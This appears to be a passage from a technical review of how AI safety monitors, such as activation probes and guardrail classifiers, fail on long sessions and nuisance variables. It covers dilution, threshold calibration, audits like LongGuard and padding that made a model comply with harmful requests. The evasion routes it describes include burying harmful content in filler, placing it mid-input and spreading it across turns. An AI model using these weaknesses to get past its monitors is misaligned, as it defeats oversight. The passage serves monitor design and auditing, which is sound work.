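They tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get around the safeguards. They set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. Smoothing and the weighted loss each reduced the share of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most. However, they cut the exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, so the test provides little evidence about much longer sessions.

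Smoothing removes isolated spikes in token scores but not the sustained high scores produced by long runs of alarming vocabulary. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that misclassified discussion of in-game strategy as harmful intent because they gave too much weight to such words.

### The Gemini probes on very long inputs

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026) has the clearest measurements of both dilution and accumulated false alarms. The researchers trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on about 3,200 prompts, none of them long.

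The researchers also chose each probe's threshold on short prompts, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They then tested the probes on long inputs, of which the benign ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Pooling rule | Long attacks missed (%) | Long benign inputs flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13 | 0.5 |
| Exponential average, then maximum | 1.73 | 13.55 |
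| Attention | 87.88 | 0.0 |
| Attention in training, hard maximum in use | 0.0 | 43.97 |
| Hard maximum in training and use | 0.4 | 7.76 |
| Windowed attention, then maximum | 3.03 | 1.23 |
| Attention, with long inputs in training | 1.34 | 1.17 |

The mean probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and nearly all the long ones. The attention probe did little better, missing 9.98% of short attacks and 87.88% of long ones. It had learned which tokens to weight in short prompts, but in long ones the small weights on hundreds of thousands of irrelevant tokens presumably added up.

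The probes have several attention heads, each with its own learned weights, and the score is the sum over heads. The hard maximum replaces each head's attention average with the value of its highest-scoring token. This removes dilution, but the variant that missed no long attacks flagged 43.97% of the long benign inputs, compared with 1.88% of the short ones. If false alarms were independent, about 30 short prompts joined together would also be flagged about 44% of the time.

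Much of the 43.97% comes from using a threshold chosen on short text. In another analysis, the researchers weighted missed attacks one fifth as heavily, which led to stricter thresholds. The same type of probe then flagged 3.82% of long benign inputs and missed 2.16% of long attacks, but it missed 24.13% of short attacks, up from 8.35%. No single threshold worked well at both lengths, so this probe would probably benefit from a separate threshold for each.

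The researchers selected windowed attention for further work. It computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest:

score = max over t of (w_(t−9)v_(t−9) + … + w_t v_t) / (w_(t−9) + … + w_t)

The denominator contains only ten weights, so text elsewhere in the session can't dilute the average. A single token can still dominate a window if its weight is high enough, but this didn't happen often in the test. With the same threshold it used for short prompts, the probe missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long benign inputs.

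An attention probe trained on long inputs did about as well, so attention can handle long sessions if the probe is trained on them. But training cost 22 times as much. The activations for inputs of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the accelerators' memory, so the training program had to keep loading them in parts.

The ranking of the better probes is uncertain. After the researchers removed long attacks that overlapped with the training data, at most 436 remained, so the selected probe's 3.03% miss rate means at most 13 misses. When they resampled their training runs, the selected probe reliably had a lower overall error than the older designs, but they couldn't distinguish it from two other new designs.

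Windowing lowers performance only slightly on shorter text. On a range of ordinary classification tasks with another model, the median AUROC was 0.979 for windowed attention and 0.983 for plain attention. But windowing doesn't solve problems unrelated to length. The selected probe missed 26.25% of attacks spread over several turns and 42.46% of attacks written by a model (automated red-teaming).

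### A recurrent probe trained on labelled chunks

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its model Beam and reported in November 2026. The probe uses a recurrent memory of 128 numbers instead of a fixed pooling rule within the session. The memory is updated much like an exponential average, except that the network sets each new token's weight from that token's activations. The probe can therefore retain information about a suspicious request through pages of routine output.

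They also changed the unit of labelling. A language model divided each training conversation into chunks, each containing a distinct request, action or explanation. Further model calls then judged every chunk by answering a fixed set of policy questions. If an answer was uncertain, these calls could follow both possibilities, and they labelled the chunk only if all the outcomes agreed. This produced about 1.04 million labelled chunks from 52,387 conversations. The chunks are used only for training and evaluation, since the probe itself reads the session continuously, unlike text classifiers that split a long input into pieces.

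To test the effect of the labels, they trained otherwise identical probes with one label per chunk or one per session. The table shows one of three matched pairs. The scores are AUROCs computed only over false-positive rates of up to 10% and rescaled so that chance is still 0.5.

| Training labels | Finding harmful requests | Finding harmful assistance | Finding harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
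| One per chunk | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| One per session | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |

A session label indicates that harm occurred somewhere in the session, but not where. Probes trained with such labels were slightly better at ranking whole sessions and much worse at finding the harmful part. The other two pairs showed the same pattern.

### Calibrating on whole sessions

Alfano and colleagues calibrated the thresholds on whole sessions because one false flag can interrupt an otherwise harmless session. Their procedure for a 5% target was:

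1. Score each chunk by its highest token score.
2. Find one threshold for user requests and another for the model's assistance, so that each flags 5% of benign chunks of its type.
3. Subtract the relevant threshold from each chunk's score, and take the highest result in the session.
4. Move both thresholds by the same amount until at most 5% of benign validation sessions are flagged.

On the test set, the resulting thresholds caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and flagged 5.44% of benign sessions, but only 0.80% of the chunks in benign sessions. The published counts imply about 13 scored chunks per benign session, so independent errors at the 0.80% rate would have flagged about 10% of these sessions rather than 5.44%. False alarms evidently cluster in certain sessions. Even with clustering, thresholds that flagged 5% of the chunks in benign sessions could have flagged many more sessions, since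 independent errors at that rate would flag about half of them.

The probe also flagged 21.0% of the chunks labelled benign in harmful sessions. When the researchers inspected these chunks, many seemed to contain harmful content, so the true false-positive rate there is probably lower.

Recall measured on whole sessions can hide late detection. The probe flagged 94.1% of the 2,828 harmful sessions at some point, but in 795 of them the first flag came after the first harmful chunk. It came within that chunk in 1,586 sessions and before it in 279. A late flag may be enough for reviewing an account, but not for stopping the first harmful answer.

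Architecture also mattered more for locating harm within a session than for finding harmful sessions. At the 5% setting, the recurrent probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 88.4% for an attention probe and 83.3% for a probe without memory. All three detected between 92.7% and 94.1% of harmful sessions.

### False positives by session length

Alfano and colleagues used the same thresholds to test the probes on 3,217 benign coding sessions from another dataset, the longest with 1.02 million tokens. The recurrent probe flagged 0.56% of the sessions, the probe without memory 0.65% and the attention probe 1.62%. These rates are far below 5%, probably because the calibration sessions included many difficult cybersecurity requests and ordinary coding is easier to recognise as harmless.

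Among sessions longer than 128,000 tokens, the recurrent probe flagged the fewest of the three, at 0.56%. That is only 18 sessions, spread over six length groups. The group with the longest sessions has 339, so one flagged session changes its rate by 0.3 percentage points. The overall rate is reassuring, but there are too few flagged sessions to show how quickly false positives increase with length.

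Detection also declined as more text came before a chunk, both for the probes and for language models that read the text. Alfano and colleagues measured this only on synthetic sessions, to keep the source of the data constant. They caution that the content also differed with length, so length alone may not explain the decline. Only 29 sessions continued past 128,000 tokens, so the estimate for the longest group is imprecise.

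The source of the sessions also affected false positives. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 2.48% of benign synthetic sessions and 6.93% of benign deployment sessions.

### Choosing a pooling rule and a unit of calibration

For evidence confined to a short passage, the highest windowed average is a sensible first choice. The window should be about as long as the passage. Suppose k harmful tokens each raise the score by a, and every token has independent noise with standard deviation σ. In a window of w tokens, the harmful passage raises the average by

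(a / σ) · min(w, k) / √w

standard deviations. With a = σ and a passage of 20 tokens, this is 2.2 for a window of 5 tokens, 4.5 for 20, 2.0 for 100 and 0.9 for 500. A window that is four times too long costs as much as one that is four times too short.

Real token scores aren't independent, so averaging removes less noise than the formula assumes. With very long windows, slow drift can also move the most extreme window average as a session grows, as Mallappa showed in an audit of windowed confidence. The probes discussed here use short windows of 10, 16 and 40 tokens.

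When harm builds up over many turns, each short window may look harmless. Mean or attention pooling can combine the evidence in short conversations, as in McKenzie and colleagues' tests, but in long ones it needs protection against dilution. Two options are a recurrent state and attention with decay, which gradually reduces the weight of old tokens. OpenAI uses attention with decay, according to Alfano and colleagues' comparison of published probes.

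The developer should compare these rules on sessions as long as those in deployment. Long benign sessions are usually available even if long attacks are scarce, and a few hundred of them would have revealed the 43.97% false-positive rate before anyone used the Gemini variant.

Whether to calibrate a threshold per passage or per session should depend on what a flag does. If one flag interrupts the session, the operator should set the threshold by the share of benign sessions with at least one flag. If a flag only sends a passage to a classifier that uses more compute, the operator can tolerate many more false alarms from the probe, because each one only uses some extra compute. In the 2026 Anthropic system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, while the whole system flagged only 0.05%. The operator of such a system needs to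 measure the first stage's compute per passage and the final interruptions per session.

Session-level calibration still depends on how long the calibration sessions are. Suppose false alarms occur at a constant rate per token, and the operator sets a threshold that flags 1% of benign 20,000-token sessions. The same threshold would flag about 10% of benign 200,000-token sessions and 40% of benign million-token sessions. The operator should also check the false alarm rate within each length group, and recalibrate when users start running longer sessions.

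Length-specific thresholds are harder to apply to live sessions than to finished texts, because the final length isn't known yet. A monitor can raise its threshold as tokens accumulate, which limits false alarms but makes harm late in a session harder to catch. Alternatively, it can use a fixed threshold high enough for the longest sessions, but this lowers recall in all the shorter ones.

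## Finding nuisance variables other than length

A score that is well corrected for length can still follow a text's subject, its writer or the software that prepared it. The search for such variables resembles the tests for length:

1. List everything that differs between the positive and negative cases besides the property itself, such as source, topic, writer, formatting and recording conditions.
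2. For each variable, build a baseline that sees nothing else and compute its AUROC on held-out data.
3. Hold the variable fixed by comparing only cases that share its value, or change it in a sequence without changing the label.
4. Report the false-positive rate and recall for each group at the threshold in use.

Steps 2 and 3 exposed the silence shortcut in spoofed-speech detection. For step 1, *BAID* (2025) is a useful source of candidate variables, since it compares how AI-text detectors perform by the writer's age, dialect, formality and politics, among other things.

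A baseline can score perfectly in step 2 because of how the data was assembled. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) collected 1,882 Russian documents from archives and four families of language models. A classifier given only the name of each document's source had a median AUROC of 1.0, because no source supplied both human and machine text. High accuracy on such a corpus can't rule out that a detector uses traces of the source, though the baseline's score doesn't prove that it does.

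Kirichenko therefore also compared machine texts with each other, keeping authorship fixed by having the same model write on the same task under differently worded instructions. When the instructions changed, three machine-likeness scores fell and a fourth, from a language-model judge, rose. In another test, reformatting a text without altering its words changed a confident "machine" verdict to "human", because the preprocessing software separated headings from prose at a different point.

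### Likelihood against a background model

When a nuisance variable affects the probability of the whole sequence, a second model can sometimes cancel its effect. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a model on DNA from ten classes of bacteria and tested whether it gave lower probability to classes that biologists discovered later. Every fragment had 250 letters, so length couldn't affect the results, but the log-likelihood still had an AUROC of only 0.626.

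The likelihood depended heavily on GC-content, the share of DNA letters that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. A fragment from an unknown class could get a high likelihood just because its mix of letters was easy to predict.

Ren and colleagues treat a sequence x as a background part x_B, which reflects general composition, and a part x_S with patterns specific to the familiar classes. If the two are independent,

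log p(x) = log p(x_B) + log p(x_S)

Now subtract the log-probability under a second model p₀ that has learned only the background:

log p(x) − log p₀(x) = [log p(x_B) − log p₀(x_B)] + [log p(x_S) − log p₀(x_S)]

If both models predict the background equally well, the first bracket is close to zero and the score depends almost entirely on the specific patterns. We can compute the score without labeling each letter as background or pattern.

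The background model has the same architecture and was trained on the same DNA after a random share of the letters, usually 10% to 20%, had been replaced. The replacements break up longer patterns but keep most of the letter composition.

In an invented example, a model trained mostly on DNA with 65% GC-content assigns a probability of 32.5% to each of G and C, and 17.5% to each of A and T. It also recognises some patterns in a familiar fragment.

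| | Familiar fragment | Unfamiliar fragment |
|---|---|---|
| GC-content | 50% | 65% |
| Log-probability from composition | −358 | −335 |
| Gain from recognised patterns | 15 | 0 |
| Total log-probability | −343 | −335 |
| Log-ratio to a perfect background model | 15 | 0 |

The plain likelihood ranks the unfamiliar fragment as more normal, and the ratio reverses the order.

On the real DNA, the ratio was roughly independent of GC-content and raised the AUROC to 0.755, compared with 0.697 for the best alternative, an adapted version of ODIN, which relies on a classifier's confidence. A model trained on pictures of clothing gave higher likelihood to handwritten digits because digits have more black background. The ratio helped much more there, raising the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994. The bacteria were probably harder because many unfamiliar classes are close relatives of familiar ones, and detection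 improved with genetic distance.

The ratio cancels the effect of composition only as well as the background model captures it. Replacing letters at random also evens out the composition. With 15% replaced, 65% GC-content becomes 62%, and a background model that learned this mix would shrink the gap in the example from 15 to about 10. If the background model still recognises some of the specific patterns, the ratio also removes part of the signal. Composition can also be real evidence, which the ratio discards. Related bacteria tend to have similar GC-content, so an unusual value may sometimes point to a new class.

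*Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) uses a similar argument to explain why AI-text detectors flag careful human prose. An ideal test would divide a text's probability under machine authorship by its probability under human authorship. Mean surprisal approximates only the numerator, so any predictable text looks machine-written.

Smirnov measured how often a detector rated formal human writing as more machine-like than informal human writing, as an AUROC where 0.5 means no preference. The AUROC was 0.675 for mean surprisal and 0.907 for log-rank, but 0.454 for Binoculars and 0.328 for Fast-DetectGPT, which both compare a text with what a model predicted. On these texts, Fast-DetectGPT was therefore about as biased against informal writers as mean surprisal was against formal ones, although Smirnov describes both Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars as escaping the problem.

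For trained detectors, predictability seems to be both a nuisance variable and evidence of machine authorship. Smirnov matched human and machine texts on how typical they looked in a detector's internal representation. With matching, the AUROC on text from unfamiliar generators fell from 0.85 to 0.58, while on familiar journalism it stayed at 0.99. So most of the detector's ability to recognize text from new generators came from the same signal that leads it to flag formal human writing. To catch 90% of text from new generators, one detector had to flag 69% of formal human writing from other sources. None of the retraining methods Smirnov tried fixed this without reducing detection or moving the errors to another group.

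### Source and editing style

Source can have a large effect even when the overall false-positive rate is exactly on target. In Janga and Zhan's tests, a log-likelihood threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate on pooled data flagged 13.2% of 50-token human passages from Wikipedia but only 0.8% of those from news. Recall was almost the same on both sources (12.3% and 11.9%).

The detector flagged human passages slightly more often than machine ones on Wikipedia, but on news it was about 15 times as likely to flag a machine passage as a human one. The pooled rates, 4.9% of human passages and 9.7% of machine ones, describe neither source. Conformal calibration within each source would correct the false-positive rates if the operator knows where each text comes from, but the detector would still have almost no power on Wikipedia.

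Sources differ in topic, genre and writers all at once. To isolate style, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared documents before and after professional editing. They used 135,389 pairs from an English editing service, where native-speaking editors had revised manuscripts by non-native writers, and ran 13 detectors on both versions. Company policy allowed the editors to use AI only to check for mechanical errors. These are some of the false-positive rates:

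| Detector | Before editing (%) | After editing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 19.2 | 8.5 |
| RADAR | 76.0 | 71.3 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 24.9 | 29.5 |
| LastDE+ | 20.1 | 25.9 |
| Log-likelihood | 99.7 | 99.7 |

The same edits shifted some detectors' scores toward human and others' toward machine. Scores from MAGE, a trained classifier, fell by an average of 0.03 for the least edited fifth of documents and 0.21 for the most edited fifth. However, the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in any detector's score changes, so it is a poor predictor of how much a single document's score will change.

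Across 13 detectors, the false-positive rate on manuscripts written before ChatGPT ranged from 0% to 100%. This range is a poor measure of the detectors, because Park and colleagues converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1 and used a cut-off of 0.5 for all detectors. They warn that the absolute rates depend on this choice. For log-likelihood, the cut-off flags any text with a mean log-probability above −5. Janga and Zhan's 200-token human passages averaged −3.46, so nearly all ordinary prose of that length would be flagged.

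The published conversion for Binoculars also appears to be reversed, since it gives higher machine scores to higher ratios, although low ratios suggest machine text. If so, its 0% false-positive rate isn't reassuring.

The paired changes are better evidence, but they also depend on the cut-off. A detector that already flags almost every text can't flag many more after editing. The study has no edited machine texts, so it can't show whether editing makes human and machine writing harder to tell apart.

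### The evidence on non-native writers

The concern about non-native writers comes largely from a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues. On average, seven detectors flagged as AI-generated 61.3% of 91 English-test essays by Chinese students and 5.1% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The usual explanation is that a limited vocabulary makes text more predictable.

Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, ran a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same essays. It flagged 23.1% of the Chinese students' essays and none of the Americans', a smaller but not negligible gap. Plagramme's scores were almost unrelated to the essays' surprisal, so predictability doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. The two groups also differed in age and writing task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of native language.

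In Czech, by contrast, essays by non-native writers had a higher mean surprisal than those by native schoolchildren (3.48 against 3.19). Al Ali and colleagues explain that limited vocabulary lowers surprisal while grammatical errors raise it, and that errors matter more in Czech because its word forms are more complex. They found no consistent bias in three kinds of detector. Plagramme, for example, flagged 2% of non-native essays and 1% of native ones.

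One of the researchers' own classifiers at first looked biased against non-native writers, with a false-positive rate of 47.6% for them and 28.4% for native writers. The native essays contained non-breaking spaces, an invisible character that was absent from the classifier's training data and that it apparently treated as a sign of human writing. After the researchers replaced these with ordinary spaces, the native rate rose to 57.6% and the apparent bias reversed.

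In the largest of these comparisons between groups of writers, *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) ran 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American school students. They estimated the effect of being an English learner with a regression that also included essay length, perplexity, gender, race and economic status. Most detectors were more likely to flag learners' essays. For four of them, the effect was statistically significant and accounted for at least 5% of the regression's explanatory power.

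The table compares these four with the three detectors that best separated human from machine essays. The last column shows how much higher learners' essays scored on average.

| Detector | AUROC | Higher score for learners |
|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 0.994 | 0.001 |
| Glimpse | 0.948 | 0.047 |
| Binoculars | 0.907 | 0.010 |
| BiScope (Essay) | 0.805 | 0.016 |
| Ghostbuster | 0.667 | 0.143 |
| DeTeCtive (MAGE) | 0.477 | 0.180 |
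| Zippy | 0.262 | 0.135 |

The three detectors with the largest gaps worked poorly on these essays, and two of them did worse than chance. The most accurate detector treated the groups almost identically. This fits the claim in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native writers.

If detectors flag learners' essays because the essays are more predictable, controlling for perplexity in the regression removes part of the effect that harms learners. An average over all learners can also hide differences among them. For example, Stowe and colleagues found that detectors flagged non-White learners much more often than White ones.

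Length may also contribute to the gap between native and non-native writers. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin reported a significant gap only for texts under its 300-word minimum.

Correcting a writer's grammar can also raise the score. In Smirnov's tests, minimal corrections to non-native essays added 0.15 to 0.21 to a detector's estimated probability that the text was machine-written. The increase was about three times as large as for writing that was already fluent. The evidence no longer supports a general rule that detectors flag non-native writers, but some clearly do. The direction of the bias depends on the detector, the language and the writer's proficiency, so an operator needs false-positive rates for the writers whose text the detector will score.

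### Benchmarks whose wording gives away the label

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) looked for nuisance variables in benchmarks for testing hallucination detectors. Four of the six benchmarks it examined put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt, and differences in wording often reveal which is which.

The TxtEmb baseline measures only the word overlap between the hallucinated answer and the reference answer, without access to the model. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. It was at chance on the other two benchmarks, where models generated their answers freely and a judge then labelled them.

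Hussain and Kantarcioglu then tested 22 detection methods on one large model and a few of them on eleven others. Methods that exploited the wording scored between 0.85 and 1.00 on the first four benchmarks. On HaluBench, one of the two benchmarks with freely generated answers, every method that needed no labels was near chance, while two supervised probes, SAPLMA and the researchers' own DRIFT, still scored about 0.91.

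On RAGTruth, the other benchmark with free answers, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, as expected from detectors with no signal. But the test was too small to rule out a modest real signal. The held-out fifth of the data contains about 100 answers, roughly 30 of them in the smaller class, so a detector with no signal could easily score anywhere from 0.38 to 0.62.

The collapse doesn't isolate the effect of wording either, because the free-answer benchmarks also differ in subject, difficulty and labelling. A stricter test would keep the same questions and have a model answer them without seeing the candidate answers. The 0.91 on HaluBench also needs its own baselines, because HaluBench mixes several domains. If hallucinations are more common in some of them, a supervised probe can gain accuracy by recognising the domain, and TxtEmb can't detect that.

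### Probes that react to single words

Vocabulary is an obvious candidate nuisance variable for a monitor, because experts doing harmless work use the same technical terms as attackers making harmful requests. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* attributes the problem partly to how developers train probes.

The label usually covers a whole exchange, and the training loss gives most weight to the highest-scoring tokens or windows. If a technical term appears in many harmful exchanges, the probe can reduce its loss by scoring that term highly wherever it occurs, without learning anything about what the user wants. Adding harmless examples with the same terms should reduce this, but earlier probes trained on many such examples still produced false positives.

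The proposed method changes the loss in two ways. It first averages token scores over sliding windows of 16 tokens, then takes the mean of the eight highest windows instead of weighting the single highest most heavily:

exchange score = (1/8) · (sum of the eight highest window averages)

It also adds a penalty for uneven window scores, with more weight on the windows that look suspicious. The penalty applies only to harmless exchanges, because a harmful exchange may contain evidence in several places. Applying it to harmful exchanges too made detection worse.

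The first change does less than it seems to, because the windows move one token at a time and overlap. A lone token with a score of 32 among zeros raises 16 consecutive windows to an average of 2. The eight highest windows are all among these, so the exchange score is 2, the same as the maximum. The penalty is therefore probably what discourages reactions to lone words. Using windows that don't overlap would be a more direct way to require several pieces of evidence.

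On exchanges about biology, the method raised recall at a 1% false-positive rate by a relative 36% or so over strong earlier probes. On general high-stakes conversations, it beat the closest earlier probe by 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points on a version of AUROC that emphasises low false-positive rates, and the best of the other probes sometimes did better. Those conversations averaged about 300 tokens, compared with 3,000 for the biology exchanges, and used a looser definition of harm. In use, the probe goes back to pooling scores with an exponential average, so the method changes what the probe learns but not how it pools scores.

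A developer can check for keyword reliance by scoring harmless text that contains many of the technical terms. The false-positive rate on this text should be close to the rate on harmless text about other subjects.

### Tokenisers and batch padding

Software can also introduce nuisance variables. A tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, usually keeps common words from its training data whole and splits rare ones into pieces. If that data is mostly English, the same message can take many more tokens in Kazakh or Czech than in English.

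How finely a tokeniser splits text affects every score that counts tokens. If a sentence has a total surprisal of 60, its mean is 3.0 when the tokeniser makes 20 tokens and 1.5 when it makes 40, so finer splitting makes the text look more predictable. A model that predicts the language poorly will also assign a higher total surprisal, which raises the mean. The net effect is hard to guess, and two languages with the same mean surprisal may not be equally predictable to their readers.

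Length bins and windows also change with the tokeniser. Janga and Zhan counted length in GPT-2 tokens, so a threshold for their 50-token passages applies to a different amount of text under another tokeniser. A monitor's 16-token window might cover a dozen English words but only a few words in a language that the tokeniser splits into smaller pieces.

Dividing surprisal by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the direct effect of token counts when an operator changes the scoring model. It doesn't make languages comparable, because the amount of meaning per character varies between writing systems. Calibrating separately for each language and tokeniser is safer.

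Batching is a less visible source of error. Text software adds special padding tokens to the shorter texts in a batch, just as speech software adds zeros to short recordings. This is unrelated to padding that a writer adds to a text. A mask makes the model ignore these tokens. If the mask is missing or wrong, a text's score can depend on which other texts are in its batch.

Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, simulated a failure to mask padding by placing up to 128 unmasked padding tokens before each prompt in ten language models. Internal activations shifted most in older Llama models and small Qwen models, and four or more padding tokens sharply reduced the quality of some of these models' answers. Gemma models were hardly affected. Llama 3.1 8B refused most harmful requests with fewer than 32 padding tokens, but with 128 it complied with 77.5% of them.

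Himelstein and colleagues left the tokens unmasked on purpose, so their results show how much damage a masking error can do, not how often such errors occur. They didn't test a probe or detector, but a probe uses the same activations, so its scores could shift too. Checking for this takes little compute. An operator can score a few hundred texts one at a time, then again in batches with much longer texts. The two sets of scores should be identical apart from small rounding differences.

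## Auditing a monitor against padding

To find errors from batch padding, an operator only has to score the same texts twice. Padding that a writer adds needs a larger test, because the monitor has to read it as part of the text. The audit measures whether a finished monitor still gives the right verdict on an item surrounded by irrelevant text:

1. Collect short labelled items, both harmful and benign.
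2. Choose a grid of total lengths, positions for the item and kinds of neutral filler. Each combination is a cell.
3. Freeze the monitor's thresholds, prompts and software before scoring anything.
4. Score every item alone and in each cell, and record every change of verdict.
5. Report recall and the false-positive rate for each cell, with intervals.
6. Pass the monitor only if its worst cell meets limits declared in advance.

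Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, carried out much of this procedure on 15 guardrails, which are classifiers built from language models that label a prompt or response as safe or unsafe. (Two of the models appear twice, with a strict and a loose setting.)

### Items, positions and filler

Chen and colleagues took labelled prompts and responses from 17 public safety benchmarks. They added filler to each item to reach one of eight total lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words, and placed the item at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. This gave 2,200 harmful and 1,600 harmless samples at each length.

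They drew the items separately for each length, so their recall figures for short and long inputs come from similar but not identical sets of items. This matters little with thousands of samples, but an auditor with a few hundred items should use the same ones in every cell.

The filler must not change an item's label. Chen and colleagues cut Wikipedia articles into passages and discarded any passage that one of several guardrails marked unsafe. This keeps harmful text out, but it also removes harmless passages that trigger false alarms. The screening guardrails came from the same list as the tested ones, so false-positive rates measured with this filler are probably too low for ordinary text. It would be better to have people, or an unrelated model, remove only the harmful passages.

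Recall also depends on the kind of filler. In a smaller test with six guardrails, Chen and colleagues replaced the English Wikipedia text with real chat conversations, computer code or Chinese Wikipedia text. From the shortest to the longest inputs, recall fell by 41 percentage points with conversations, 35 with code and 33 with Chinese Wikipedia. At the longest length, it was 27% with conversations and 49% with code, so the filler should resemble the traffic that the monitor will read.

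Filler on the same subject as the item gave recall 2 to 4 points higher than random filler did. The item's position had a larger effect. For prompts, the difference in recall between items at the ends and items in the interior grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384 words.

The grid also needs a cell with very little filler. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested guardrails on systems that retrieve documents to help answer questions. Adding five harmless documents changed 10.9% of verdicts on harmful queries and 8.4% of verdicts on responses. For the queries, 72% of the changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

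A single document caused most of this effect, and raising the number to ten usually added little. She and her colleagues conclude that length probably isn't the main cause. But their documents were short, so even ten probably totaled far fewer than 32,000 words. An auditor who doesn't also test one short added passage could mistake a reaction to any added text for an effect of length.

### Recall and false positives in LongGuard

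Average recall fell by 50 points, while the average false-positive rate fell by only 1.3. The table shows six of the guardrails, with false-positive rates calculated from the published recall of safe content.

| Guardrail | Recall, 256 words (%) | Recall, 32,768 words (%) | False positives, 256 words (%) | False positives, 32,768 words (%) | Unparseable outputs, 32,768 words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
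| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7 | 68.9 | 18.9 | 20.1 | 6.5 |
| PolyGuard | 91.9 | 50.3 | 32.8 | 22.2 | 0.0 |
| NemotronGuard V3 | 78.1 | 16.9 | 13.7 | 45.9 | 36.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1 | 14.5 | 7.9 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| WildGuard | 86.4 | 0.1 | 16.3 | 43.1 | 39.7 |
| ShieldGemma | 41.5 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 73.1 | 23.0 | 13.3 | 12.0 | 6.0 |

The average false positive rate stayed stable because large changes in opposite directions offset each other. As length grew, eleven guardrails flagged fewer harmless inputs and four flagged more. Those four were also the ones that often failed to produce a readable verdict at the longest length.

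Chen and colleagues counted an unparseable output as a miss on a harmful input and a false alarm on a harmless one. This makes NemotronGuard V3 look worse than chance, since it appears to flag harmless inputs more often than harmful ones. A deployed system would treat all such outputs the same way. If it blocks the input, recall and false positives both rise, and if it lets the input through, both fall. An auditor should report the rate of unparseable outputs separately, then count them as the deployed system would.

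ShieldGemma has a different problem: it labeled every long input safe. Its scores might still rank harmful inputs above harmless ones, in which case a separate threshold for long inputs could recover some recall. The auditor should save the scores as well as the verdicts, and test any new threshold on items that weren't used to choose it.

General-purpose language models can also be poor monitors of long transcripts. Martin and Roger, in *Classifier Context Rot*, found that such models miss dangerous actions more often when a transcript contains a lot of harmless activity. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, found that some models become more suspicious of benign sessions as the sessions get longer.

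### Separating dilution from length

In a longer input, the harmful passage makes up a smaller share of the text, and the guardrail also has more text to process. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues built a second set of inputs consisting entirely of copies of one harmful item, so the harmful share stays at 100% at every length.

| Rest of the input | Recall, 256 words (%) | Recall, 32,768 words (%) | Change (points) |
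|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral filler | 76.0 | 25.1 | −50.9 |
| Copies of the harmful item | 85.4 | 67.5 | −17.9 |

(These averages count each of the 13 models once, in its strict setting if it has two.) Length without dilution therefore caused a drop of about 18 points, and dilution probably explains most of the other 33.

The split is only approximate. A text that repeats one passage for 32,000 words is very unusual, which may account for some of the 18 points. But the copies also give the guardrail many chances to detect the harm, which could hide part of the length effect. An auditor could check by fixing the length and varying the number of copies.

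### The attention evidence

When a guardrail gives its verdict at the end of an input, each attention head divides a fixed total weight among the tokens it has read. In six guardrails, Chen and colleagues measured the share of this weight that went to the harmful passage. As inputs grew 128 times longer, the share fell to between a third and a fifth of its original value, so the heads still favored the passage to some extent. When copies of the passage filled the input, the share rose.

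The gap between the model's internal scores for "unsafe" and "safe" also shrank with neutral filler, but it did not shrink consistently with repeated content. Across 48 combinations of guardrail and length, attention to the passage correlated with this gap at 0.65 after controlling for length, and the gap correlated with recall at 0.83. Because the 48 points come from only six guardrails, differences between guardrails could explain part of both correlations.

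Interventions give better evidence. On inputs of 8,192 words or more, average recall was 47.8%. Hiding everything except the harmful passage and the guardrail's own instructions raised it to 70.2%. With an equal amount of random filler visible instead of the harmful passage, the guardrails still flagged 24.0% of inputs. Some of the original 47.8% may therefore come from a general tendency to flag inputs, regardless of the harmful passage.

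They also picked the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured the harmful passage and multiplied those heads' attention to it by eight. Recall rose by 6.4 points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads slightly lowered it. These heads contribute to detection, but the gain is small compared with the loss from padding, so their weaker attention to the passage probably explains only part of that loss.

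### Chunked detection and attention sharpening

Chen and colleagues tested two remedies that need no retraining. Chunked detection splits the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, runs the guardrail on each piece and flags the whole input if any piece is judged unsafe. A harmful passage then makes up a large share of at least one piece.

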